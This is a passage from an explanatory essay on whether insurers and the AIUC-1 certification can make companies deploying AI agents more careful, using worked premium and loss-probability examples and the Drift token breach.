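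AIUC-1 has an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, because a company cannot pass AIUC-1 with paperwork alone. Regular retesting also suits agents, because their behaviour can change whenever a vendor replaces the model. Unlike an ordinary certification company, an insurer that has to pay for failures has a reason to make the tests hard.

That reason is weaker if the company that writes the standard only arranges policies and other insurers pay the claims. AIUC would then earn more by certifying more agents and would bear little of the cost when one failed. Its tests also have the usual limits of attack testing. No one has published a comparison of losses at certified companies and similar uncertified ones, which would be the best evidence for AIUC-1.

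The retailer also has to check whether the certificate and the policy cover its own deployment of the agent or only the vendor's. If the agent passed its tests with read-only access but the retailer lets it issue refunds, the retailer can learn little about its own risk from the results. A policy that insures only the vendor's liability leaves the retailer facing the same cap.

### Can insurers make deployers more careful?

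Insurers can reward good security without waiting for a court ruling or a new law. The identity check costs the retailer $25,000 a year and cuts its expected losses by $40,000. A fully insured retailer has little reason to pay for the check, because the insurer gets the benefit. But if the insurer lowers the annual premium by $30,000 for retailers that have the check, the retailer gains $5,000 a year and the insurer gains $10,000. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack basic controls. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication.

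However, the insurer has to know that the check is worth $40,000, and it has very little data on losses from agents. Suppose it covers 100 retailers without the check, each with a 5% yearly chance of a serious loss, and 100 with the check, each with a 1% chance. It should expect five losses a year in the first group and one in the second. But in any year the first group has about a 12% chance of two losses or fewer, and the second about a 26% chance of two or more, so the insurer could easily fail to see after one year that the check works. By the time it has several years of claims, the retailers will be using different models.

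These figures also depend on losses being independent, but thousands of agents may run on one model or platform. The stolen Drift tokens exposed more than 700 organisations at once. If 700 insured companies each claimed $100,000 after a similar attack, insurers would owe $70 million for one event. Insurers therefore have good reason to exclude agents or set low limits, even for careful deployers.

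Cyber insurance has improved companies' security less than policymakers had hoped, according to a study by MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. Insurers lacked reliable data and, before ransomware losses mounted, often competed by asking less of their customers.

Insurers therefore cannot yet judge whether one well-designed agent is safer than another. But they can already require controls that are useful even without precise risk estimates, such as a cap on total refunds or an access token limited to one customer's orders. Both are ordinary software, so an insurer could test them before selling or renewing a policy.
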